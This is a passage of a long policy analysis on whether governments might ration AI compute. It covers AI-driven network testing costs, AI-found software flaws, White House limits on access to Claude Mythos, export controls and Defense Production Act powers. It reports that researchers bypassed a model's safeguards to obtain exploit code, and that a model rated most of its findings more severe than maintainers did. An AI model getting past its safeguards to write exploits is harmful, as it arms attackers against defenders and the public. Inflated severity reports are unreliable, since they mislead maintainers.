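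|---|---|
| One year | about 17,400 |
| 30 days | about 212,000 |
| One week | about 909,000 |

If the programme runs over a year, it needs fewer accelerators than the 20,000 that a buyer could book in a single order in early December. To finish in a week, it needs a number equal to about 6% of all the AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026. The median test takes 15 hours from start to finish however many chips are available, so a government can't get an answer within an hour by seizing more accelerators.

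Testing a real network may cost more than testing one in a laboratory. Large companies have cloud accounts, forgotten servers and thousands of users, which the model would have to explore. Testers also have to work slowly and ask permission on a live system, because a careless test can stop a factory. If a real test cost ten times as much, the programme would be a noticeable expense for a state. It would cost $16.8 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, and occupy about 174,000 accelerators all year.

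Some networks may also withstand attacks that use any realistic amount of computing power. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in its simulated network attacks but 52% in tasks on avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, though the two testers may mean different things by "hardened".

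Other factors lower the cost. The median price fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Many suppliers have much weaker networks than Zero Energy, so a cheaper model would do. The 100,000 companies also use a lot of the same software, so a flaw in a common program has to be found only once. AISI's test of its own platform is some evidence that the simulated price is realistic, because a five-step attack in a working cloud environment cost £150, close to the price in the simulation. On balance, $168 is probably too low for a big, well-run company and too high for a small one.

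The estimate excludes labour. If an engineer spent one hour reading the report of each test, at $100 an hour, the reading would cost $1 billion, not including any repairs.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed it in September for the security firm VulnCheck. Of the 26,153 findings, Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and had reported another 2,096 to the software's maintainers without a confirmed fix. Most of the rest were still waiting for somebody to check them. Anthropic wrote in the ledger that "independent human triage and review is the rate limiting step".

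Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that by November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Open reports had more than doubled in about two months, while fixes had risen by 15.

The ledger probably undercounts the repairs. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and Garrity noticed that the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. But even 421 is under 2% of the findings, so using more chips for the search would have added to those waiting to be fixed.

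The quality of the reports is part of the problem. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five findings from Mythos, and one turned out to be a real vulnerability. A volunteer who gets a dozen alarming reports a week has to read them all to find out which ones matter.

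Large software organisations have coped much better. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in a speech that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These organisations have many engineers who know the code and can approve changes. For them, more inference leads to more repairs, so a shortage of chips could hold them back.

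Small open-source projects are short of maintainers' time. AI models can save some of that time by reproducing each flaw, removing duplicate reports and attaching a tested patch. But someone still has to accept the patch, and then every organisation that runs the program has to install it. If a government had to choose between renting 1,000 accelerators and paying maintainers, it would have good reason to start with the maintainers. At $11 an hour each, the accelerators would cost about $96 million a year, enough to pay several hundred engineers.

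Many victims are even further behind. In late November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, helped by "cheap, capable open models" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used only known weaknesses, and a company that hasn't installed last year's updates doesn't need a model to find new ones.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Rationing compute can't remove this asymmetry. A hospital that lets an AI agent act freely on its own network may lose the network, whereas an attacker loses very little by accidentally breaking a system. Defenders therefore have to stop and get approval, so one with ten times the attacker's compute may still be slower.

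### The PHP emergency and other surges

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many site owners feared that attackers using AI would attack before they could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

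An emergency like this changes the relative need for chips and people. The maintainers had already released the update, and the remaining work fell to the owners of millions of sites, who could all do it at the same time. Most only had to install the update. Others had to find old copies of PHP, check that the new version didn't break their own code, or search their logs for intruders. A model can help with all of these tasks.

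Suppose a government wanted agents to examine a million sites within a day. If each examination took 10 million tokens, the work would need about 116,000 accelerators for those 24 hours, and renting them would cost about $31 million. If the agents only searched the logs quickly, the cost might be closer to $1 a site, or $1 million in all. A state could easily afford either, but it could not rent 116,000 accelerators for a single day unless a cloud company had agreed to it beforehand.

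The case for government priority looks best during a short surge in demand. Keeping 116,000 accelerators in reserve all year would cost about $11 billion, compared with $31 million for the one day on which the government needs them. Average demand from cyber defence is not a good reason to displace other customers, because the state could buy the computing power it needs. A surge might be, but only if the extra inference produces results that people can act on within the same few days. A sudden order to search a thousand more open-source projects would not meet that condition, because its results would wait in the maintainers' queue.

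The October incident is still weak evidence that governments need such a power. Nobody seems to have reported that a lack of compute held up any site owner that week, and the outcome was decided by the leak, the patch and how quickly people installed it. Wars may be a better example, because commanders can act on a model's output at once and an opponent sets the timetable. But the reported peak in the Iran war came to between a few hundred and a few thousand accelerators, which the Pentagon could have contracted for in advance.

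## What happened when the White House limited access to Claude Mythos?

In April 2026, officials in Washington reportedly feared that a compute shortage would hurt their own use of Claude Mythos. They tried to keep other customers from using the model but did not claim any chips, though this would have been a natural time for governments to start rationing compute instead of restricting models. The evidence for the officials' fear comes from anonymous sources, and Anthropic publicly denied that compute was the problem.

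### Seventy more companies

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April but judged its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and then to about 40 other organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was also using the model.

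Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened at one point to invoke the Defense Production Act, and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. In February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but by April many of them wanted to use Mythos. "Every agency except War wants to," an unnamed administration official told Axios for *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

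On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Claude Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120. The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials worried about security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new companies without hindering the government's own use, according to an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. An unnamed administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

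David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was reportedly among those who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The company had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*).

A recent breach gave grounds for the security worry. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. They guessed the model's web address from the company's naming habits and used a contractor's access. Anthropic had failed to prevent this and was now asking to more than double the number of organisations with access.

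An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "compute is not a constraint" in a statement printed in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and added that the company was talking with the government about "bringing additional parties in". Axios cut some words right after "constraint", so Anthropic may have qualified the denial. Publicly, the White House said only that it was "balancing innovation and security". It seems to have relied on persuasion, without invoking any legal power.

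In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from 50 organisations to 150, in more than 15 countries, although officials had earlier opposed an expansion to 120. It is unclear whether the White House agreed to this or stopped resisting.

### First access by executive order

Meanwhile the administration was working on a general rule. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) summarised a New York Times report that in early May some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release. The main argument was about how early the government should get them. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

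The White House text works in three steps:

1. The NSA's director decides, with a classified test of hacking ability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. In April officials wanted fewer users, but this provision could add thousands.

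The order gives the government time with a model but no claim on the chips that run it. During the 30 days, the trusted partners can't compete with the government for capacity to run the model because they don't have access yet. Once they do, the agencies have no reserved share of that capacity and no priority in using it.

One part of the order could save compute, though it doesn't mention the subject. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that participants don't all scan the same programs. If 100 companies rely on one open-source library and each spends 30 million tokens searching it, they use 3 billion tokens between them, when one shared search might find most of the same flaws for 30 million. (Repeated searches do find some extra flaws, so the other 99 are not a complete waste.)

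Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days, until early September, to draw up a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across the military and the spy agencies. It calls for new secure facilities, if Congress funds them, but doesn't direct anyone to take capacity from existing customers. By early June the administration therefore had separate policies for access to models and for its own compute, and neither involved rationing.

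### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later an export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in allied countries.

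The directive didn't give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

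The administration, by contrast, claimed that Anthropic had been unwilling to apply the necessary patches, according to Tyler Cowen in The Free Press. Anthropic disputes this. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which was eager to resume selling its product. The company reports that Commerce Department testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the government has still not published most of its case for the directive.

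In public, officials talked about security. Sacks, quoted by InfoQ (2026), wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would then go "back into general release". Within days, more than 30 people from industry and universities asked for the model back, partly because defenders needed it to patch their networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*).

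The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions. AFP described them as "a small group of US cybersecurity firms" in Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), and the list is undisclosed. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

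### Agencies with and without Mythos

Federal agencies also had trouble getting Mythos, and the known reasons have little to do with chips. On 10 June agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview around then, two months after the launch. A week later, people familiar with the matter said CISA was still waiting for clear guidance (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

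The NSA, by contrast, lost some of its access. It was among the early users, and officials seem to have wanted to protect its access when they objected to the 70 companies. But on 23 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency no longer had Mythos 5, the newer model. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

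Giving the government priority for computing power would have solved neither problem. CISA needed instructions, and the NSA's obstacle was its own department's dispute with the supplier. Defenders who needed the model that summer would probably have benefited more from a rule allowing agencies to buy it and specifying how to use it than from an extra thousand accelerators.

### Who has decided since July

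OpenAI went through a similar process with GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited the model to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", in the company's words, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Approving each customer would give the government much more control than receiving a list of them. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

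The same ambiguity surrounds Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order called for. The White House's launch statement (2026) describes a service that collects reports of software flaws, checks them and ranks the repairs, and doesn't mention approving customers or dividing up compute. But on 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for their lists of partners. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

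Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can volunteer for the arrangement and then find that it needs approval for every partner. After the export controls in June, a developer also had reason to think that refusing could hurt it.

In early August the White House showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it, but officials don't plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that outsiders don't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework, unlike the published order, contains anything about capacity, such as a promise to serve agencies first.

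The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September gives some idea of how the system works in practice. OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which resembles Glasswing, got the model first, and paying customers were due to get it within days (Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026)). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, got the version with the model's full hacking abilities.

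In this case, the company announced the limits and the government was one of the first users, which is close to what the June order describes. As of early September, access to a new model with strong hacking abilities therefore depended on how the developer staged the release and on a private understanding with the White House.

### Fewer users instead of reserved chips

In April, officials cited a shortage of compute as a reason to restrict a model. The forecast predicts nearly the opposite, that a government will take the chips it needs and let the release go ahead.

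The objection doesn't fit any of the usual forms of compute allocation. Keeping 70 companies from using one model resembles a denial of access, but they could still use as much compute as they liked for anything else. Nobody set an amount of compute for the government or an order of priority. Anthropic could have used the capacity it saved for a training run or its ordinary chatbot customers, which wouldn't have helped the NSA.

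Giving government accounts priority would have been a more precise remedy. Suppose Anthropic had a fixed pool of chips for Mythos, fully in use, and divided it equally among the organisations with access. Going from 50 organisations to 120 would cut each one's share from 2% to about 0.8%. If government agencies went first, they would lose nothing however many companies joined, and the newcomers would wait longer. An ordinary contract can promise this kind of priority.

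One obstacle to negotiating a guaranteed share of Anthropic's capacity was the government's own supply-chain designation, which barred the company from contracts with the Pentagon, including the NSA, a Pentagon agency. Civilian agencies could still do business with Anthropic. The White House may have opposed the expansion partly because asking for fewer customers required no contract. This is a guess, but it would explain why officials chose such a blunt method.

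Even with a contract, the 70 companies would probably have had to wait, because priority access to compute would not reduce the risk that one of them lets a hacker in. Rationing compute could have replaced the limit on users only if compute had been the sole reason for that limit, and officials gave no compute-related reason for the June controls.

The closest thing to an actual allocation came when the government lifted the controls and Anthropic promised it "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". The company didn't say how much, and the promise doesn't cover the NSA's daily operations. The same package gave the government earlier access to new models. The government therefore obtained compute in addition to control over releases, and it obtained both from a company that badly wanted its product back.

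This is only one case, and an unusual one, because the supplier was fighting the Pentagon in court throughout. It supports the forecast's claim that officials will notice scarcity and want to protect their own share, but it is evidence against the claim that they will then leave releases alone. Whether officials should have rationed compute is a separate question, but with a guaranteed share, the NSA would have had one less reason to keep Mythos from companies that wanted to repair their software.

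### Was the compute worry real?

If Anthropic's denial is accurate, there was no shortage, but White House officials could still have sincerely believed there was one.

A rough estimate shows how both sides could have believed what they said. Suppose each of the 70 companies gave Mythos 100 tasks a day at 10 million tokens each. At 1,000 tokens a second per accelerator, they would need about 810 accelerators. If a model as large as Mythos managed only 100 tokens a second, they would need about 8,100. If each company also ran 1,000 tasks a day, they would need about 81,000. For comparison, Anthropic later decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips. The new users might have been barely noticeable or a serious strain, depending on how heavily they used the model, and officials may have assumed heavier use than Anthropic did.

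There are good reasons to think the worry was sincere. Officials who relied on the model that spring had probably noticed Anthropic's outages and peak-hour limits. In May the White House approved billions of dollars for the spy agencies' chips, and in June the memorandum ordered the computing roadmap. These actions strongly suggest that the administration cared about compute, but they don't show that it believed 70 companies would crowd out the NSA.

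The best evidence on the other side comes from June. Six weeks after officials had reportedly worried about access for 70 more companies, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it said reached hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they presumably need similar chips. If the government's access had been precarious in April, this launch should have alarmed officials far more. Yet Sacks, who had reportedly doubted Anthropic's capacity, publicly said he hoped Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible.

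Capacity may have improved between April and June. New chips could have arrived from one of Anthropic's deals, or the newer model may have needed less computing power than Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also still rationing use. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on most plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to use separate credits. So the June launch makes a severe and lasting shortage unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out in April.

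In June, officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though they reportedly thought Anthropic's competitors had more compute. The reasons made public were about cybersecurity, so security concerns alone were evidently enough to justify a limit. Officials probably did worry about compute capacity in April, but it was the weaker of their two reasons, and they would have opposed the expansion even without that concern.

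Better evidence exists, or at least should exist, in a few places:

- *Anthropic's server records* for April and May would show how full its machines were and whether requests from government accounts had to wait. If the agencies never waited and there was capacity to spare for the newcomers, the shortage wasn't real.
- *The negotiations* could reveal motive. If Anthropic offered the agencies guaranteed capacity and officials still cited compute as a reason to refuse the 70 companies, the compute argument was probably a pretext.
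- *Internal estimates* from before 29 April would help in the other direction. An official who sincerely feared a shortage would probably have asked somebody how many tokens the NSA expected to use. A memo with such a figure would be hard to explain if the worry was invented afterwards.
- *The terms of the June expansion* to 150 organisations matter because they would show what changed. Officials who had been worried about chips should have asked for proof of new capacity, while officials worried about hackers should have asked for better controls on who could log in.

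Some government records on the access decisions may become public. The legal group Protect Democracy requested them in August under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)). The Act applies to federal agencies, so the requests could produce emails and memos, although agencies can withhold classified material. It doesn't cover Anthropic's server records, which only the company, a court or Congress could make public.

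## Which legal powers let a government claim or ration computing power?

In April 2026 the White House relied on persuasion to keep Claude Mythos from 70 more companies. If officials had wanted to claim part of Anthropic's computing power by law, they would most likely have used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 to steer industry towards the needs of the Korean War. Federal agencies routinely use the DPA to have their orders filled before other customers', and there is little doubt that they could do the same with AI services. The DPA also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" more generally, but presidents have barely used that power since the 1950s, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to AI.

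Three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles are still in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Title III lets the government pay them to expand production, through loans, grants and purchase commitments. Title VII includes the power to demand information from them. President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report large training runs relied on this Title VII power, so it is a weak precedent for ordering a company to hand over chips.

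### What Title I allows

The main powers are in a single sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the president do three things:

- *Put orders first.* A company must perform contracts that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others.
- *Compel acceptance.* A company that is capable of filling such an order can't simply turn it down.
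- *Allocate.* The president can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what terms, as far as he thinks national defence calls for it.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so defending hospitals and power companies against hackers would probably qualify. The only express exception is for contracts of employment. The government could use the Act to direct chips to the search for software flaws, but it couldn't force volunteers to fix them.

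Presidents have delegated these powers to several departments. The Energy Department handles energy, and the Commerce Department presumably handles chips and cloud services, because it covers whatever no other department does. An emergency plan that changed both a data centre's customers and its electricity supply would therefore involve at least two departments.

### Going first in the queue

The government ordinarily uses Title I of the Defense Production Act by placing rated orders. The Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR part 700, 2016) have two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. The government reserves DX for its most urgent programmes.

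The order must carry a rating and a delivery date. A delivery date is simple to set for a crate of servers but less so for inference, which an agency uses continuously. An order for inference would have to specify an amount and a time, such as 300 accelerators for the whole of March or 864 tasks by Tuesday noon, because a request for "enough" access to a model such as Mythos would be very hard to enforce.

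A supplier normally has to accept a rated order, which takes priority over unrated orders under the Defense Production Act. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can manage, and it can't refuse because it would lose unrated business. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points to two other grounds for refusal. A company may reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for a product or service it doesn't supply. The Commerce Department can override both grounds.

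A supplier has to rearrange its schedule only if it can't otherwise deliver on time, so an order that fits into idle hours doesn't displace other customers.

The rating also extends to suppliers. A cloud company that needs more servers to fill a rated order passes the rating to the server maker, which passes it to Nvidia. But the Act doesn't bind factories in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best chips. A rated order can therefore change who gets the next delivery but do little to change how many chips arrive.

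Federal agencies routinely use the Defense Production Act to give their orders priority over those of other customers. They issued more than 2.5 million of these "rated" contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, or nearly a thousand a day, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, which cites the Government Accountability Office. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority to demand priority access to Anthropic's models "well established", as long as it asks for the same product that other customers get.

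In April, a rated order on Anthropic's usual terms could probably have put the National Security Agency ahead of the 70 newcomers. The Pentagon had just blacklisted the company, and that political obstacle was larger than the legal ones.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Allocation orders are supposed to be a last resort. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out the procedure, five years after Congress told agencies to write one. Under the current version, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may allocate only if rated orders can't meet defence needs, or if relying on them would cause a "severe and prolonged disruption" to supplies for the normal economy.

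Commerce can issue three kinds of allocation order: set-asides, allotments and *directives*. A directive requires someone to do something or stop doing it, such as switching a facility from one purpose to another. The table gives an invented example of each kind, with a rated order for comparison.

| | Chips | Data-centre space | Model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order | Nvidia ships an agency's servers before its commercial orders | A cloud company gives an agency the next free cluster | A developer runs an agency's requests first |
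| Set-aside | Nvidia holds back 5% of next quarter's deliveries | A cloud company keeps 100 of its 1,000 accelerators available | A developer reserves capacity for a million tokens a second |
| Directive | Nvidia ships fewer gaming chips and more AI chips | A cloud company moves a building from training to inference | A developer pauses video generation |
| Allotment | At most 10,000 new accelerators go to a named programme | At most 200 accelerators go to a named use | At most a billion tokens a day go to a named use |

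The allotment is the least certain of these powers. Its definition covers the quantity authorised "for a specific use to promote the national defense". If "to promote the national defense" describes the use, an allotment can cap the computing power a missile programme gets but not what a video app gets. If the phrase describes the purpose of the cap, an allotment can cap both. A government that wanted to limit video generation would be safer using a directive, which can prohibit the use of selected services.

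The rules bar Commerce from using allocation orders to ration at the retail level. It could probably make a developer reserve a tenth of its capacity, but not decide how many questions each subscriber may ask. They also bar it from making one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

That last limit depends on what Commerce is allocating. Suppose three cloud companies have 1 million, 600,000 and 400,000 accelerators, and the government needs 100,000. If they shared the burden equally, each would give up 5%, or 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000. But if officials want one particular model, only its developer can supply it. If they wanted Mythos, Anthropic would argue that the government was allocating inference and that its competitors were giving up nothing, while the government would reply that it was allocating Mythos, which only Anthropic could supply.

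Commerce must write a plan before it allocates anything. The plan must include a determination that the programme serves national defence, the exact percentages or quantities, the start and end dates, and an evaluation of the effect on civilians. The department could have most of this ready before an emergency, but if it didn't, it would have to find out during the emergency how many accelerators each company owns and what the company uses them for. A rated order is therefore a much more realistic tool for the first few days.

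These limits are mostly in the department's own rules. The statute itself is far looser, and a later administration could amend the rules.

### Controlling the whole civilian market

Congress did put one important limit in the statute. The president can't use Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without first making two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence.
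2. The government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without a "significant dislocation" of the material's normal distribution, severe enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

The second finding concerns the hardship civilians would suffer if the government met its needs without managing the market. If agencies claimed so many chips that hospitals and banks lost their cloud service more or less at random, the president could take control of distribution and share out the remaining chips.

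Most of the government's known needs would fail this test. The reported peak in the Iran war used a few thousand accelerators at most, too few to have much effect on the market. A crash programme to test 100,000 company networks in a week would need about 909,000 and affect the market far more. Scarcity would also have been easier to show in May 2026 than in December, by which time rents had begun to fall.

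Under Commerce's rules, the secretary sends written findings through two White House advisers to the president, who must approve them. This needn't take long. On 18 March 2020, five days after declaring an emergency over COVID-19, President Trump made the findings for "health and medical resources" in a single sentence and let the health secretary add items later. An order about computing power could look much the same, whether or not anyone had done the calculations to support the findings.

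### Is inference a material, a service or a facility?

The US Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, so the government can probably allocate inference whichever of these it counts as. The classification still matters because the Act's test for controlling the civilian market mentions only a "material".

The U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2023) defines the relevant terms. *Materials* include components and products, so a chip is a material. *Facilities* include buildings and services relating to their use, which fits data centre space well. *Services* include any effort needed for national defence programmes or for the use of a critical technology item, and this category best fits time on a model that someone else is running.

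If inference is a service, a literal reading would let the president control its distribution across the whole economy without making either finding. The text's history gives this reading some support. In 1991, Congress added "services" to the allocation power but left the civilian-market test unchanged. In the same law, it rewrote a similar test for energy supplies to cover "materials, services, and facilities", which suggests that it left services out of the civilian-market test deliberately.

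A decent counterargument is that the definition of materials also includes services ancillary to their use, and running a model is arguably ancillary to using a chip. Trump's 2020 order also treated materials and services together, covering the distribution of materials "including applicable services". A cautious administration would make both findings anyway, because doing so takes only a paragraph and removes one of the company's better arguments in court.

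### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company dropped its contract's ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance by that Friday.

The dispute over what the military could do with Claude is the best available test of how far Title I applies, although it was not about how much computing power the military got. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the deadline, argues that the law's reach depends entirely on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

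Rozenshtein considers two possible demands. In the first, the government wants the same model without the contractual restrictions. Officials could argue that only the terms would change, and that the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he likes. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so this would be a new product. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the allocation power is so broad.

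In the second scenario, the government makes Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety training. This looks much more like demanding a new product. Officials could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, but a court might not accept that argument. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute, so the government would be in a stronger position under the DPA.

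Much of the doubt comes from how rarely the broader powers have been used. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents had rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The main exception is the pandemic, when two administrations redirected medical supplies. He described the wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for products those companies don't normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state that power clearly, which it didn't do.

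The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, which makes judges sceptical when an administration claims a vast power based on ambiguous wording, could also limit use of the DPA. The Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It threatens the DPA less than it threatened the tariffs, because the DPA is explicitly about directing industry.

This analysis is fairly favorable to government rationing of computing power. An agency has its strongest legal case under the Act when it asks for more time on an existing model on the usual terms. Its case is weaker if it also wants the model changed or wants to use it in ways the developer forbids.

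The Pentagon is not known to have issued an order. Instead, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country couldn't do without the company's technology. But a threat can work without an order. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get results through consultation just because such a power is available, and an AI company negotiating with the White House knows that the power exists.

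### Compensation and lawsuits

The government pays for a rated order as it would under any contract, at the supplier's normal price. A set-aside is less generous. The supplier can't raise its prices for the reserved capacity, and Commerce's allocation rules provide no payment for the time it stands idle. At $11 an accelerator-hour, holding back 100 accelerators for 30 days could cost a cloud company $792,000:

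100 accelerators × 720 hours × $11 = $792,000

A cloud company required to set aside computing power might sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop. The government would reply that the cloud company keeps its chips and only has to hold capacity for a particular kind of customer. Courts rarely award much for such temporary restrictions, so the company would probably lose unless the set-aside was large or long.

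Displaced customers are in a worse position. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages that result from obeying an order, so if an order stops a start-up's training run for a week, the start-up can't recover its losses from the cloud company. Its chances of recovering them from the government depend on what it had bought, as two cases from the First World War show.

In one Supreme Court case, the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract for cheap steel. The Court decided in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. In another case, International Paper had a right to draw water from a power company's canal, and lost the water when the government claimed all the electricity the company could generate. The Court ruled in 1931 that this was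 a taking. A customer with a pay-as-you-go cloud account is in much the same position as Omnia, while a developer with a three-year lease on a particular cluster has at least some chance of being treated like International Paper.

A company could also object on free speech grounds, though the objection is weak against an order that only requires it to serve the government first. Rozenshtein considers it an open question whether forced retraining would make a company express values it rejects, but an order for 300 accelerators doesn't require the company to express anything. A directive that shut down one kind of output, such as political chatbots, would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

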